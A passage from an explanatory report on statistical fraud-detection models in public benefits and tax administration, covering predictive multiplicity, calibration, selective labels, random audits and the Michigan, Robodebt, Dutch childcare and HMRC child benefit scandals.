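Sometimes the yes-or-no answers differ too. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, which *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines as the existence of competing models that perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions. The table adapts the paper's simplest example to 100 benefit claims.

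| Moved house? | Irregular income? | Claims | Truth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | Correct | No flag | Flag |
| No | Yes | 25 | Wrong | Flag | Flag |
| Yes | No | 25 | Wrong | Flag | Flag |
| Yes | Yes | 25 | Correct | Flag | No flag |

Both models catch all 50 wrong claims, and both wrongly flag 25 people. Each is 75 per cent accurate, and their precision is the same. But none of the 25 people wrongly flagged by Model A are flagged by Model B, so whether an honest claimant gets a letter depends on which model the agency bought.

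Marx and colleagues also prove that two equally accurate models can disagree on a share of cases at most twice their error rate. Even when that rate is low, the models can flag many different people, because flags are rare too. In the example of 100,000 claims, the model flags only 4.14 per cent and is wrong about 3.74 per cent, so an equally accurate model could disagree with it on up to 7.48 per cent. That second model could catch the same 1,200 wrong claims and wrongly flag 2,940 entirely different people.

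Real models usually overlap more than that. On records from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, Marx and colleagues found that replacing the best model with one only 1 per cent less accurate could change the predictions for 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent, the prediction depended on which of the competing models one chose. Singh and Castillo report less conflict in Catalonia. They built 78 similarly accurate models, and two picked at random gave the same prediction for a given person 91 per cent of the time. All 78 gave the same prediction for about 70 per cent of people, and most of the disputed cases were near the threshold.

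Differences in method account for some of the gap between the two results. Marx and colleagues searched exhaustively for the most conflicting model, whereas Singh and Castillo collected the models their software came across while searching for fairer ones. Singh and Castillo's models also had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation, which limited how much their classifications could differ. Even so, 3 in 10 people could be classified differently depending on the choice of model, which is a large share.

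### Remedies and their limits

Recalibration is the easiest fix. Analysts take fresh cases with known outcomes and fit a curve that turns each raw score into the observed frequency. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression uses a series of rising steps. In Liu's tests, either method cut the calibration error of the SMOTE models from 6.1 points to about 2, and the models still ranked cases almost as well as before. However, *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) shows mathematically that Platt's curve can't properly correct a model that perfectly fits a sample from which analysts have discarded common cases. If they know what fraction they discarded, they can correct the odds directly, as in the 80-to-7.5 per cent example. Liu found that this direct correction fails for SMOTE, because the invented cases change what a typical rare case looks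 like as well as how many there are.

Recalibration gives the agency a more accurate probability. In the first table, it would change 90 per cent to 60, so officials would know to expect the 400 innocent people. But those people would still be at the top of the list, and an office that fills a fixed quota would investigate them anyway.

An agency worried about the choice of model can train several and average their scores or take a majority vote, though the result is harder to explain to the person concerned. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes using held-back cases to correct the models that conflict most, which increases agreement but loses some accuracy. Singh and Castillo prefer to give each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, by analogy with the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour. Among people released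 in 2019, this rule wrongly classed 28 per cent of those who did not reoffend as reoffenders, compared with 43 per cent for single models of the same type. However, it missed 31 per cent of actual reoffenders, compared with 17 per cent for the single models.

This rule is attractive for decisions that punish people, but it may have worked partly because the training sample was distorted. About 55 per cent of the training cases had reoffended, compared with 29 per cent of the people in the test, so the single models' scores were probably too high. Taking the lowest of 78 scores also has much the same effect as raising the threshold, so an agency should check whether raising the threshold would work just as well.

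Another option is to disregard the score when the models conflict. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving officials a "conflict ratio" for each person, which is the share of models in the minority. It is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. Developers need to vary the training data to find the conflicts. In an experiment with artificial cases, half of them impossible to classify, 10,000 models trained on the same data badly understated the amount of conflict, while 200 models trained on different random samples came close to the correct amount.

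The office then has to decide how much conflict is too much, and what happens to the people above that level. If it sends them all to an investigator, abstaining does not spare them an investigation. If it leaves them alone, some violations go unexamined. In Catalonia, requiring the models to be unanimous would have set aside the score for about 30 per cent of people. Models can also agree on a wrong answer because they were trained on the same errors. If past investigators wrongly recorded late replies as fraud, 200 models trained on their records could all flag the same honest claimant.

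Conformal prediction is a more formal way to identify uncertain cases. Analysts take past claims with known outcomes and measure how badly the model's score fitted the truth in each. For example, a score of 0.9 fits badly if the claim was correct. They then find the level of misfit that 95 per cent of these claims do not exceed. For a new claim, the method lists every answer, "correct" or "wrong", that stays within that level. If both answers are listed, the score doesn't show which is right, and the office can abstain.

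The method guarantees that the list will contain the true answer at least 95 per cent of the time, however poor the model. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that this is an average over many cases and many possible calibration samples, and that users sometimes mistake it for a statement about the individual. The difference is very large when violations are rare. A 95 per cent guarantee allows 5,000 mistakes among 100,000 claims, so an agency that flagged 4,140 people could meet it even if all of them were innocent.

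Analysts can ask for the same guarantee within particular groups, such as young claimants, but they need more data for each group. No method can give it for every individual without further assumptions about the data. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky calibration sample can also leave the real coverage well below the promised level. The guarantee holds only if the new claims resemble the old ones, so it can fail after a change in the rules or the economy. Recalibration depends on the same resemblance, which is hard to secure for an agency that knows the truth only about people it chose to investigate.

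## How can an authority know its error rates if it checks only the people it flags?

An authority's investigations show what share of its flags are right, but not how many offenders it missed. In the example of 100,000 claims, investigators open only the 4,140 flagged files. They would get the same results whether the model missed 800 wrong claims, as the example assumed, or 8,000.

| | Model missed 800 | Model missed 8,000 |
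|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Correct claims flagged | 2,940 | 2,940 |
| Precision | 29% | 29% |
| False positive rate | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Base rate | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 13% |

The false positive rate barely changes, because most claims are correct either way, but the detection rate falls sharply. A minister who has only the investigators' results therefore can't tell a useful model from one that misses nearly nine in ten wrong claims.

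Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it in 2017, and notes that medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. Courts have the same problem with bail, because they find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases him.

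### How old choices shape the next model

Suppose the agency retrains its model every year on the claims it investigated. Some landlords have begun to claim for tenants who don't exist, and the model gives these claims low risk scores because their paperwork is tidy. The agency doesn't investigate them, so the new training data contains no examples of the fraud, and the retrained model gives such claims low scores again. If the analysts add the uninvestigated claims to the training data and label them all correct, the model will learn to associate tidy paperwork with correct claims.

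*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such a loop with one police officer and two neighbourhoods. An urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each neighbourhood. Every day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. When patrols find crime 10 per cent of the time in one neighbourhood and 11 per cent in the other, she ends up spending all her time in the second. When the two rates are equal, the long-run split depends on luck and the starting number of balls of each colour, so the police never learn that the neighbourhoods are alike.

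Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because reports come in whether or not an officer is there. The quieter neighbourhood should get 48 per cent of patrols, in proportion to its crime. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it 46 per cent if reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, 38 per cent if reports have a tenth of the total weight, and 9 per cent if they have a hundredth. Benefit fraud is probably nearer the 9 per cent end of this range than burglary is, because it has no individual victim who would notice and report it.

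The runaway result depends on the police counting crimes without dividing by the number of patrols. An officer who recorded crimes per patrol would eventually find that the rates were 10 and 11 per cent. Ensign and colleagues' remedy similarly gives a discovered crime less weight the more likely the police were to be in that place. A fraud model that learns from the share of investigated claims that were wrong also avoids this problem, but it has no information about the kinds of claim that nobody investigates.

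### What statistics can repair

Analysts can partly correct for selective checking by reweighting the cases that were investigated. If investigators open 1 in 2 claims from shift workers and 1 in 50 from salaried staff, analysts can count each investigated shift worker's claim twice and each investigated salaried claim 50 times. This works only if every kind of claim has some chance of being investigated, because a group with no investigated cases has nothing to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because the cases that people find easiest to dismiss never get into the data.

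Reweighting also fails if investigators acted on something the records don't contain. Suppose they opened most of the salaried cases after tips from neighbours. Those cases would be more likely to be fraudulent than the average salaried claim, so counting each one 50 times would greatly exaggerate fraud among salaried claimants. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such hidden reasons produces misleading evaluations. Analysts who can't rule them out may have to report a range of possible error rates.

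Another method compares officials who open different shares of their files. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes it as a way to avoid guessing all the missing outcomes. If one caseworker opens 10 per cent of her files and her colleagues open 5 per cent of theirs, her results show what some of the files they left closed would have contained. The comparison is fair only if the office assigns files more or less at random, and it gives no information about files that even she would leave closed.

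### Unanswered letters and the precision figure

Even when an agency has investigated every flag, its estimate of precision can be wrong, because an investigation doesn't always establish the truth. The largest body of evidence on this comes from the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), pays to low-income workers. The IRS scores returns for risk, then writes to selected claimants, holds their refunds and asks for documents such as a child's birth certificate or school records.

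*The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) examined about 510,000 of these postal audits. The IRS refused the whole credit in slightly more than 90 per cent of them, but slightly more than half of all the audits ended in refusal because the letter never arrived or the taxpayer didn't answer. Only 20 to 24 per cent had what Guyton and colleagues call a confirmed outcome, meaning that the IRS allowed the claim or the taxpayer signed to accept the refusal. In more than three-quarters of cases, nobody clearly established whether the person was entitled to the money. An agency that presented the refusal rate as a precision of 90 per cent would be counting unconfirmed refusals as correct flags.

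Some of these taxpayers did reply, but the IRS found their documents insufficient. They then had 90 days to go to the US Tax Court. A worker who can't afford a lawyer, or doesn't understand the notice, may miss the deadline, and the case still counts in the statistics as a corrected return. The Congressional Research Service's *Audits of EITC Returns* notes that cases take less staff time when the taxpayer doesn't reply, and the IRS keeps the disputed money. An office that measures success in dollars per hour of work has little reason to follow up with these taxpayers.

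Many of the silent taxpayers were probably not entitled to the credit. The IRS had picked returns with signs of error, and it estimated that 43 to 50 per cent of all EITC claimants claimed too much. But Guyton and colleagues say the data generally can't separate intentional fraud from confusion. The true precision could be well below 90 per cent, and the precision for fraud could be lower still.

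### Checking people at random

The main remedy for selective checking is to investigate some people chosen at random, regardless of their scores. Random selection makes them similar to everyone else the agency screens, so the agency can use what investigators find to estimate its overall error rates.

The IRS audits a random sample of tax returns through its National Research Program. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the programme has audited about 15,000 returns a year, though fewer in recent years. The IRS samples separately from different income and tax-credit classes, and auditors check each return almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to build a formula that selects returns for ordinary audits. It leaves the results of ordinary audits out of that formula, which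 protects it from the kind of feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues describe.

Even a random audit can leave the error rate uncertain, because some of the people selected don't respond. Leibel (2014), in *Taxpayer Compliance and Sources of Error for the Earned Income Tax Credit*, reports that 15 per cent of EITC claimants selected for random audits of their 2006 to 2008 returns didn't take part. If these people were like similar claimants who did, claimants as a whole overclaimed 28.5 per cent of the money. If they had generally claimed wrongly, the figure was 39.1 per cent. The estimate therefore changes by more than 10 points depending on what officials assume about the missing claimants.

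The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks a sample of British benefit claims each year. For the 2025–26 estimates, its specialist team reviewed 13,043 claims, or 0.05 per cent of those in payment, by interviewing claimants and asking for evidence (*Background Information and Methodology Note*, 2026). From 3,998 Universal Credit claims, DWP estimates that it was overpaying 21 in 100 claimants of that benefit, including people no model or official had ever suspected.

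If a claimant never engages with the review, DWP initially classifies the case as fraud. If she claims again within four months, in the same circumstances and at a similar rate, DWP removes that classification. If her circumstances have changed, DWP keeps it. If she doesn't return and nobody had suspected her beforehand, DWP calls the case inconclusive and reports it separately from the main estimate. About 1.8 per cent of the sampled cases had no effective review and no evidence to explain why.

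The totals also depend on how an authority counts people who complete a review but don't send all their evidence. DWP recently began removing the assumed fraud from its estimate when such claimants later supplied the missing papers. This change reduced its estimate of Universal Credit fraud for the previous year by £130 million.

DWP's sample measures how common wrong payments are. To find out how many of them a model catches, analysts would have to run it on the sampled claims and count how many of the wrong ones it flagged. They would also have to allow for the claims the team drops from the sample. The team abandoned 426 Universal Credit cases because officials had recently acted on them or planned to, and some of these may have been under review elsewhere in DWP. If a model's flags prompted those reviews, the sample contains too few of the people the model flagged.

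### Finding violations and measuring them at once

Random audits bring in less money than targeted ones, so Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could serve the purposes of both. They replayed the National Research Program's audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results the IRS already knew. Each year, a method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, using a model that predicted how much extra tax an audit would find. The model received each year's results a year late, and the choices in the first two years were random. They repeated the test on 20 subsets of the data.

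Adaptive bin sampling sorts tax returns into bands by predicted audit result and draws more heavily from the higher bands. Every return keeps some chance of selection, so analysts can reweight the results to estimate results for the whole population. This reweighting is reliable because the agency set each return's chance of selection and so knows it exactly.

| Method | Extra tax found | Bias in estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that found under $200 |
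|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Random only | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Bin sampling found more than three times as much tax as random audits and almost removed the bias. The differences in tax between the three targeted methods were within the margin of error. Always choosing the returns with the highest predictions did not lead to a collapse like the one in the urn model, perhaps because the predictions were so rough that the chosen returns were still varied.

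The weakness of bin sampling is that its estimates vary widely from one sample to the next. Taking bias and this spread together, its estimate was typically off by about 31 per cent, compared with roughly 19 per cent for choosing only the highest predictions and 10 per cent for adding some random audits. Henderson and colleagues still prefer bin sampling because the other two methods can't guarantee an unbiased estimate, which they consider essential for many public uses. Their argument is stronger with more audits, because increasing the number from 600 to 15,000 would shrink a spread of 31 per cent to around 6, but a bias might not shrink at all. A small council with a few hundred checks a year would probably do better to reserve some of them for a plain random sample.

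### Is it fair to investigate people at random?

A random audit subjects people to an investigation without any reason to suspect them. The Taxpayer Advocate Service is an independent office within the IRS that speaks for taxpayers. Its *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) says that these audits make people "guinea pigs", who may have to pay an adviser, spend days collecting papers and put up with the stress.

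It still wants the audits to continue, because of what happened when the United States stopped an earlier random audit programme. The IRS came under pressure to end that programme after complaints in Congress in 1995, and took about a decade to bring it back. In the meantime, the IRS couldn't update its selection formulas. The service thinks this probably led to more needless audits of compliant taxpayers and less revenue, though it gives no figures. If that is right, stopping random audits moved the burden to other innocent people, who also came under suspicion.

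The service recommends paying people whose random audit finds nothing, and considering whether to waive any tax and penalties from random audits unless there is fraud. In 1995, a House committee proposed a credit of up to $3,000 for their costs, but it never became law. A waiver might also improve the data, since people would have less reason to hide mistakes.

Compensation seems a fair remedy for a taxpayer who loses a few days, but not for a claimant who loses her income. DWP suspends and then ends the benefit of people in its random sample who don't engage with the review. An honest person can therefore lose her benefit because she was randomly selected and missed the letters. An agency that runs a random check to learn about its own errors could keep paying until it has evidence of a wrong claim, and record a non-response as an unknown.

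### How many checks are enough?

If an agency investigates a random 400 of its flags and finds that 30 per cent are right, the 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 400) = 0.045

or about 4.5 percentage points either way. The true precision is probably between 25.5 and 34.5 per cent. To halve the margin, the agency needs four times as many checks.

Missed cases are harder to estimate because they are rare among unflagged people. If our agency checked 1,000 of its 95,860 unflagged claims at random, it would expect to find about 8 wrong ones. Finding 8 would be consistent with about 330 to 1,500 missed claims in total, and so with a detection rate from 44 to 78 per cent. The agency would have investigated 992 honest people and still have a wide range, but it could rule out the model in the opening table that missed 8,000.

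An error-free test is also weak evidence if it covers too few people. A system that wrongly flags 1 innocent person in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 innocent people without a mistake (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, after *n* independent trials with no errors, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. To show with this confidence that its false positive rate is below 1 in 1,000, an authority therefore needs about 3,000 error-free trials on people it knows to be innocent. If there is one error, it needs about 4,700 trials in total. To show this separately for young and old people, it needs about 3,000 error-free trials on each group.

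The trials must be independent, so 30 photographs each of 100 volunteers don't count as 3,000 trials. None of the 33 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's four deployments in early January 2026 was recorded as false, but by the same rule, 33 alerts are too few to rule out a long-run false share of up to 9 per cent.

These margins account only for chance in who was sampled, not for wrong records or missing replies, which moved Leibel's estimate by more than 10 points.

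### What an authority would have to publish

Agencies often publish how much money they save. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports DWP's estimate that counter-fraud work saved £4.5 billion over three years, and says that DWP had one machine-learning model in use and four more in development and testing. An outsider can't work out from a savings total how many innocent people an agency flagged. To show that, the agency would have to publish the following for each model and each year.

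| Figures | What an outsider could work out |
|---|---|
| People screened, threshold, and number flagged | How much of the population comes under scrutiny |
| Results of investigated flags: fraud, honest mistake, official error, underpayment, nothing wrong | Precision under a strict or a loose definition |
| Undelivered letters, missing replies, incomplete evidence, and flags not yet investigated | Highest and lowest possible precision |
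| Appeals, and decisions reversed | How many recorded violations failed to stand up |
| Random checks: how the agency chose people, how many it dropped or couldn't reach, what it found | Base rate, with a margin of error |
| How many people in the random sample the model would have flagged, split by whether their claims were wrong | Detection rate and false positive rate |
| Changes to the model, the threshold or the counting rules | Whether one year is comparable with the next |

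Numbers of people are more useful than percentages because readers can calculate margins of error from them. None of these figures reveals which details raise a person's score, though agencies may still object that publishing them would help fraudsters avoid detection. An agency worried about revealing the exact threshold could instead publish the share of people above it. The IRS keeps its selection criteria secret, yet Guyton and colleagues published the outcomes of half a million of its audits.

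## What turns a wrong flag into a false accusation?

Whether a wrong flag becomes a false accusation depends on what the office does next. Our shift worker's claim is correct, but two months' wages paid together make it look wrong. Any of five steps in the office's procedure can make her position worse.

| Step | What happens to the shift worker |
|---|---|
| Presuming guilt from a mismatch | The office treats the payroll figure as proof that she hid income |
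| Making her prove her innocence | She has to find old payslips, though the office could ask her employer for them |
| Treating silence as admission | The letter goes to an old address, and the office records a violation when she doesn't reply |
| Adding a penalty automatically | Software adds a fine for fraud, though nobody has asked whether she meant to deceive |
| Collecting before an appeal | The office takes money out of her next payments while she waits for a hearing |

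These choices can matter as much as the quality of the model. In the example of 100,000 claims, the model wrongly flags 2,940 honest people. Suppose that checking the payroll records would clear half of them, that 1 in 5 honest people doesn't answer an official letter, and that those who do answer always clear their names.

| Procedure | Honest people who lose their payments |
|---|---|
| Stop payments as soon as the model flags a claim | 2,940 |
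| The same, with a better model that makes half as many false positives | 1,470 |
| Write first, and stop payments only if there is no reply | 588 |
| Check payroll records, then write, and stop payments only if there is no reply | 294 |

Writing to people first protects more of them here than halving the model's false positives would. But the agency keeps paying the 1,200 people whose claims are wrong while it waits for replies, and it may never recover some of that money.

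Michigan, Australia, the Netherlands and Britain have all run anti-fraud programmes in which steps like these harmed thousands of people. Only the Dutch programme used machine learning.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS in October 2013, when it was short of money. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Gilman reports that the agency laid off a third of its staff when it adopted the system, including nearly all of its fraud investigation unit.

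MiDAS used fixed rules to look for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but eligibility for benefits depended on weekly earnings, so the program spread each quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost his job, and truthfully reported no earnings for the other seven. The program would assign him $500 in earnings for every week, which would make his reports look false.

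The agency then posted a questionnaire to his online account and gave him ten days to answer. Many people no longer had a reason to check their accounts, because MiDAS searched claims going back up to six years, and the agency did not email, write or phone to alert them. If he didn't answer, the system recorded fraud, ended his eligibility for benefits and added the penalty. The agency's demand for repayment gave no factual basis and often went to the wrong address. He had 30 days to appeal, but the helpline left more than 90 per cent of calls unanswered. Much of this account comes from claimants' allegations in court, but Bridge Michigan reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that it had imposed large penalties automatically.

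The state eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. The table uses results from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
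| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

The better-known error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier batch of computer-only findings. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the 22,427 cases in that batch were not fraud. The full review is a better guide to the error rate. It found a lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator, but the agency may have sent investigators stronger cases, so the difference does not prove that they prevented half the errors.

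The state said that in most of the reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The agency would have falsely accused these people even with a perfect detector of overpayments, because it inferred intent from a mismatch and a missing reply. The state may also have been too confident about the overpayments. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement, and 72 per cent of them were of findings based on wages averaged over a quarter. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers often didn't, so in many of these cases nobody established whether the claimant had been working in the weeks in question.

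The agency stopped making purely automatic findings in August 2015. In a 2017 court settlement, it agreed that a person would review every fraud allegation, and the legislature required this by law. The state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

Compensation took longer. Michigan Public (2022) reports that the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants in a class action were entitled to compensation, and the state settled for $20 million. The settlement left out many of the accused because, according to the AI Incident Database, it covered only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, 17 months after the automatic findings began. A second settlement, of $55 million, is for people who had to repay money before the agency resolved their appeals. Gilman writes that it was still awaiting final approval in April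 2025. She also describes lost homes and attempted suicides. Her figures for bankruptcies conflict, with "more than a thousand" in one place and over 11,000 in another.

### Australia's averaged incomes

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefit overpayments. It made the same assumption about earnings as Michigan's system, but over a whole year. A program that used no machine learning took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.

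Deanna Amato's test case led the government to admit in 2019 that Robodebt was unlawful. She had worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and then stopped to study. The table uses invented amounts to show how averaging would treat someone in her position.

| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnights | 13 | 13 |
| Actual pay per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit | None | Student payment |
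| Pay assumed by averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |

She earned $26,000 in the year, or $1,000 a fortnight on average. Suppose the student payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar of pay above $400 a fortnight. The program would calculate that the government had overpaid her by (1,000 − 400) × 0.5 = $300 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was studying, and give her a debt of $3,900 even though she owes nothing.

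The program assumed that people on benefits earned the same amount all year, which was wrong for almost all of those who had earnings. Research for the Royal Commission into the program, summarised on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy, found that the share of these recipients with a stable income over the year ranged from under 3 per cent of those on youth payments to between 5 and 10 per cent of those on parenting payments. For more than 80 per cent of those whose income varied, pay was at times over $200 a fortnight above or below their average.

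The department asked people to explain the mismatch, which often meant finding payslips and bank statements several years old. If they didn't or couldn't explain it, the department recorded a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to demand these documents itself. Instead, it took money from people's later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. According to extracts reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, internal legal advice assumed that an averaged debt showed a failure to report income, which could justify a penalty. The Royal Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption".

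The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment approving the latest settlement. Some of them did owe money once officials recalculated their debts without averaging, but the government had no lawful basis for demanding money from any of them based on an average alone.

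The Royal Commission in 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to look at actual income in each fortnight. The proposal that went to cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. Tribunals later repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the scheme continued.

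Outside oversight failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled a partner department while it was preparing the cabinet proposal. The Commission cleared the other four people it investigated. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

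The government cancelled or refunded the averaged debts and paid about $112 million under a 2021 settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, which the court approved in June 2026. Those who had money taken can usually choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving any loss, or apply for an individual assessment. People who lost someone to a death that a debt contributed to can also claim if they developed a psychiatric illness. Services Australia expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but the first individually assessed payments only in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

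### Full repayment in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays a childcare benefit that can cover most of a family's childcare costs. In 2013 it adopted a self-learning risk model to help choose which claims to check. Gilman explains that the model associated fraud with low incomes and ethnic minorities. Parents had to prove their innocence without being able to find out why officials suspected them or which documents were missing.

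A flagged parent then faced an unusually strict, all-or-nothing recovery rule. Suppose a nursery charges €10,000 a year, the benefit covers 90 per cent, and the mother has to pay the other €1,000 but has proof of paying only €800. Under a proportionate rule, the authority would recognise €9,800 of costs, allow her €8,820 and reclaim €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it could reclaim the whole €9,000, 50 times as much. A missing signature or an undeclared change in income could have the same result.

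The benefits law had no hardship clause, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld full recovery for years. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the tax authority could consider whether a demand was proportionate. By then, strict recovery for small mistakes had affected about 8,000 parents.

A special anti-fraud team put another group under suspicion without using the model. It investigated childminding agencies and treated their clients as suspects, on the unproven assumption that 80 per cent of the clients were fraudulent. In April 2014 the authority classed 317 clients of one Eindhoven agency as fraudsters, although officials had visited 16 of its childminders and found no evidence of fraud. By one estimate, the team's methods harmed about 2,200 families. The authority referred only about 200 of the people it had labelled as fraudsters to prosecutors, who obtained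 15 convictions and 8 settlements.

Debt collection made things worse for parents whom officials suspected of serious wrongdoing. Officials marked their files "deliberate intent/gross negligence", which excluded them from an arrangement open to other debtors, who could pay what they could afford for two years and have the rest of the debt treated as irrecoverable. A 2016 internal memo recommended applying the label automatically to anyone who owed more than €3,000, though it is unclear whether officials did so.

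There had been real fraud. Between 2007 and 2013, more than 800 Bulgarians wrongly received about €4 million in Dutch healthcare and housing allowances, because the tax authority paid first and checked later. When journalists revealed this in 2013, parliament demanded stricter enforcement. Faster checks on new claims would have dealt with this problem more directly than demanding full repayment from settled families.

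Estimates of the number of wrongly accused parents range from about 26,000 to 30,000. Gilman reports that the authorities took more than 1,600 children from affected families into foster care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Gilman says it has promised victims up to €30,000 each but has been slow to pay.

### British families who had not emigrated

In August 2025 the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began a drive to stop child benefit for people who had moved abroad. It sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which compared them with airline passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) calls this data matching. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, decided whose payments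 to stop.

The passenger data had known gaps. It included people who had cancelled their trips. It also covered only flights, so someone who flew to France and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned. Families in Northern Ireland had the same problem if they flew out of Belfast and came back through Dublin. Some records were wrong. The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a family who flew from Heathrow to Vienna for five days in 2023 and flew back to Heathrow. Two years later HMRC stopped their child benefit because it had no record of their return.

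HMRC had allowed for such gaps in a 2024 pilot. Before opening an enquiry, experienced staff checked payroll tax records for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain. For the national rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It decided the check was too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. The travel data also grew to cover five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

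HMRC stopped benefit payments when it sent its first letter. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area got a 14-page form with more than 70 questions about themselves and their partners. If they didn't reply within a month, HMRC ended their benefit.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Payroll check cleared the claimant | 527, before any suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
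| Claimants suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Suspended, then found eligible or cleared | 1,411 (39%) | 14,156 (59%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (61%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The National Audit Office's summary of its findings gives only "over 8000" eligible claimants, apparently because it leaves out the 5,327 cleared by the payroll check. Those people also lost their payments, so 14,156 is the better count of people wrongly suspended. That count may include some ineligible people, because in October 2025 HMRC began letting claimants confirm by phone that they lived in Britain, without sending documents. It may also miss eligible people who never replied and were counted among the 9,010 found ineligible.

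HMRC apologised, stopped opening new enquiries, and by mid-November had restored 5,327 payments based on payroll records. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. It restarted the programme in March 2026 with better travel data, a shorter form, and the payroll check restored to the start of the process. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments, and another month before it makes a final decision.

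### Was the algorithm to blame?

In the National Audit Office's account of the British child benefit suspensions, the Home Office looked for a departure without a recorded return, which requires no learned model, and HMRC decided to stop payments before asking any questions. This account does not support the claim that an "AI-driven system" was to blame, which appears in the OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), a partly machine-written entry in a public list of AI incidents.

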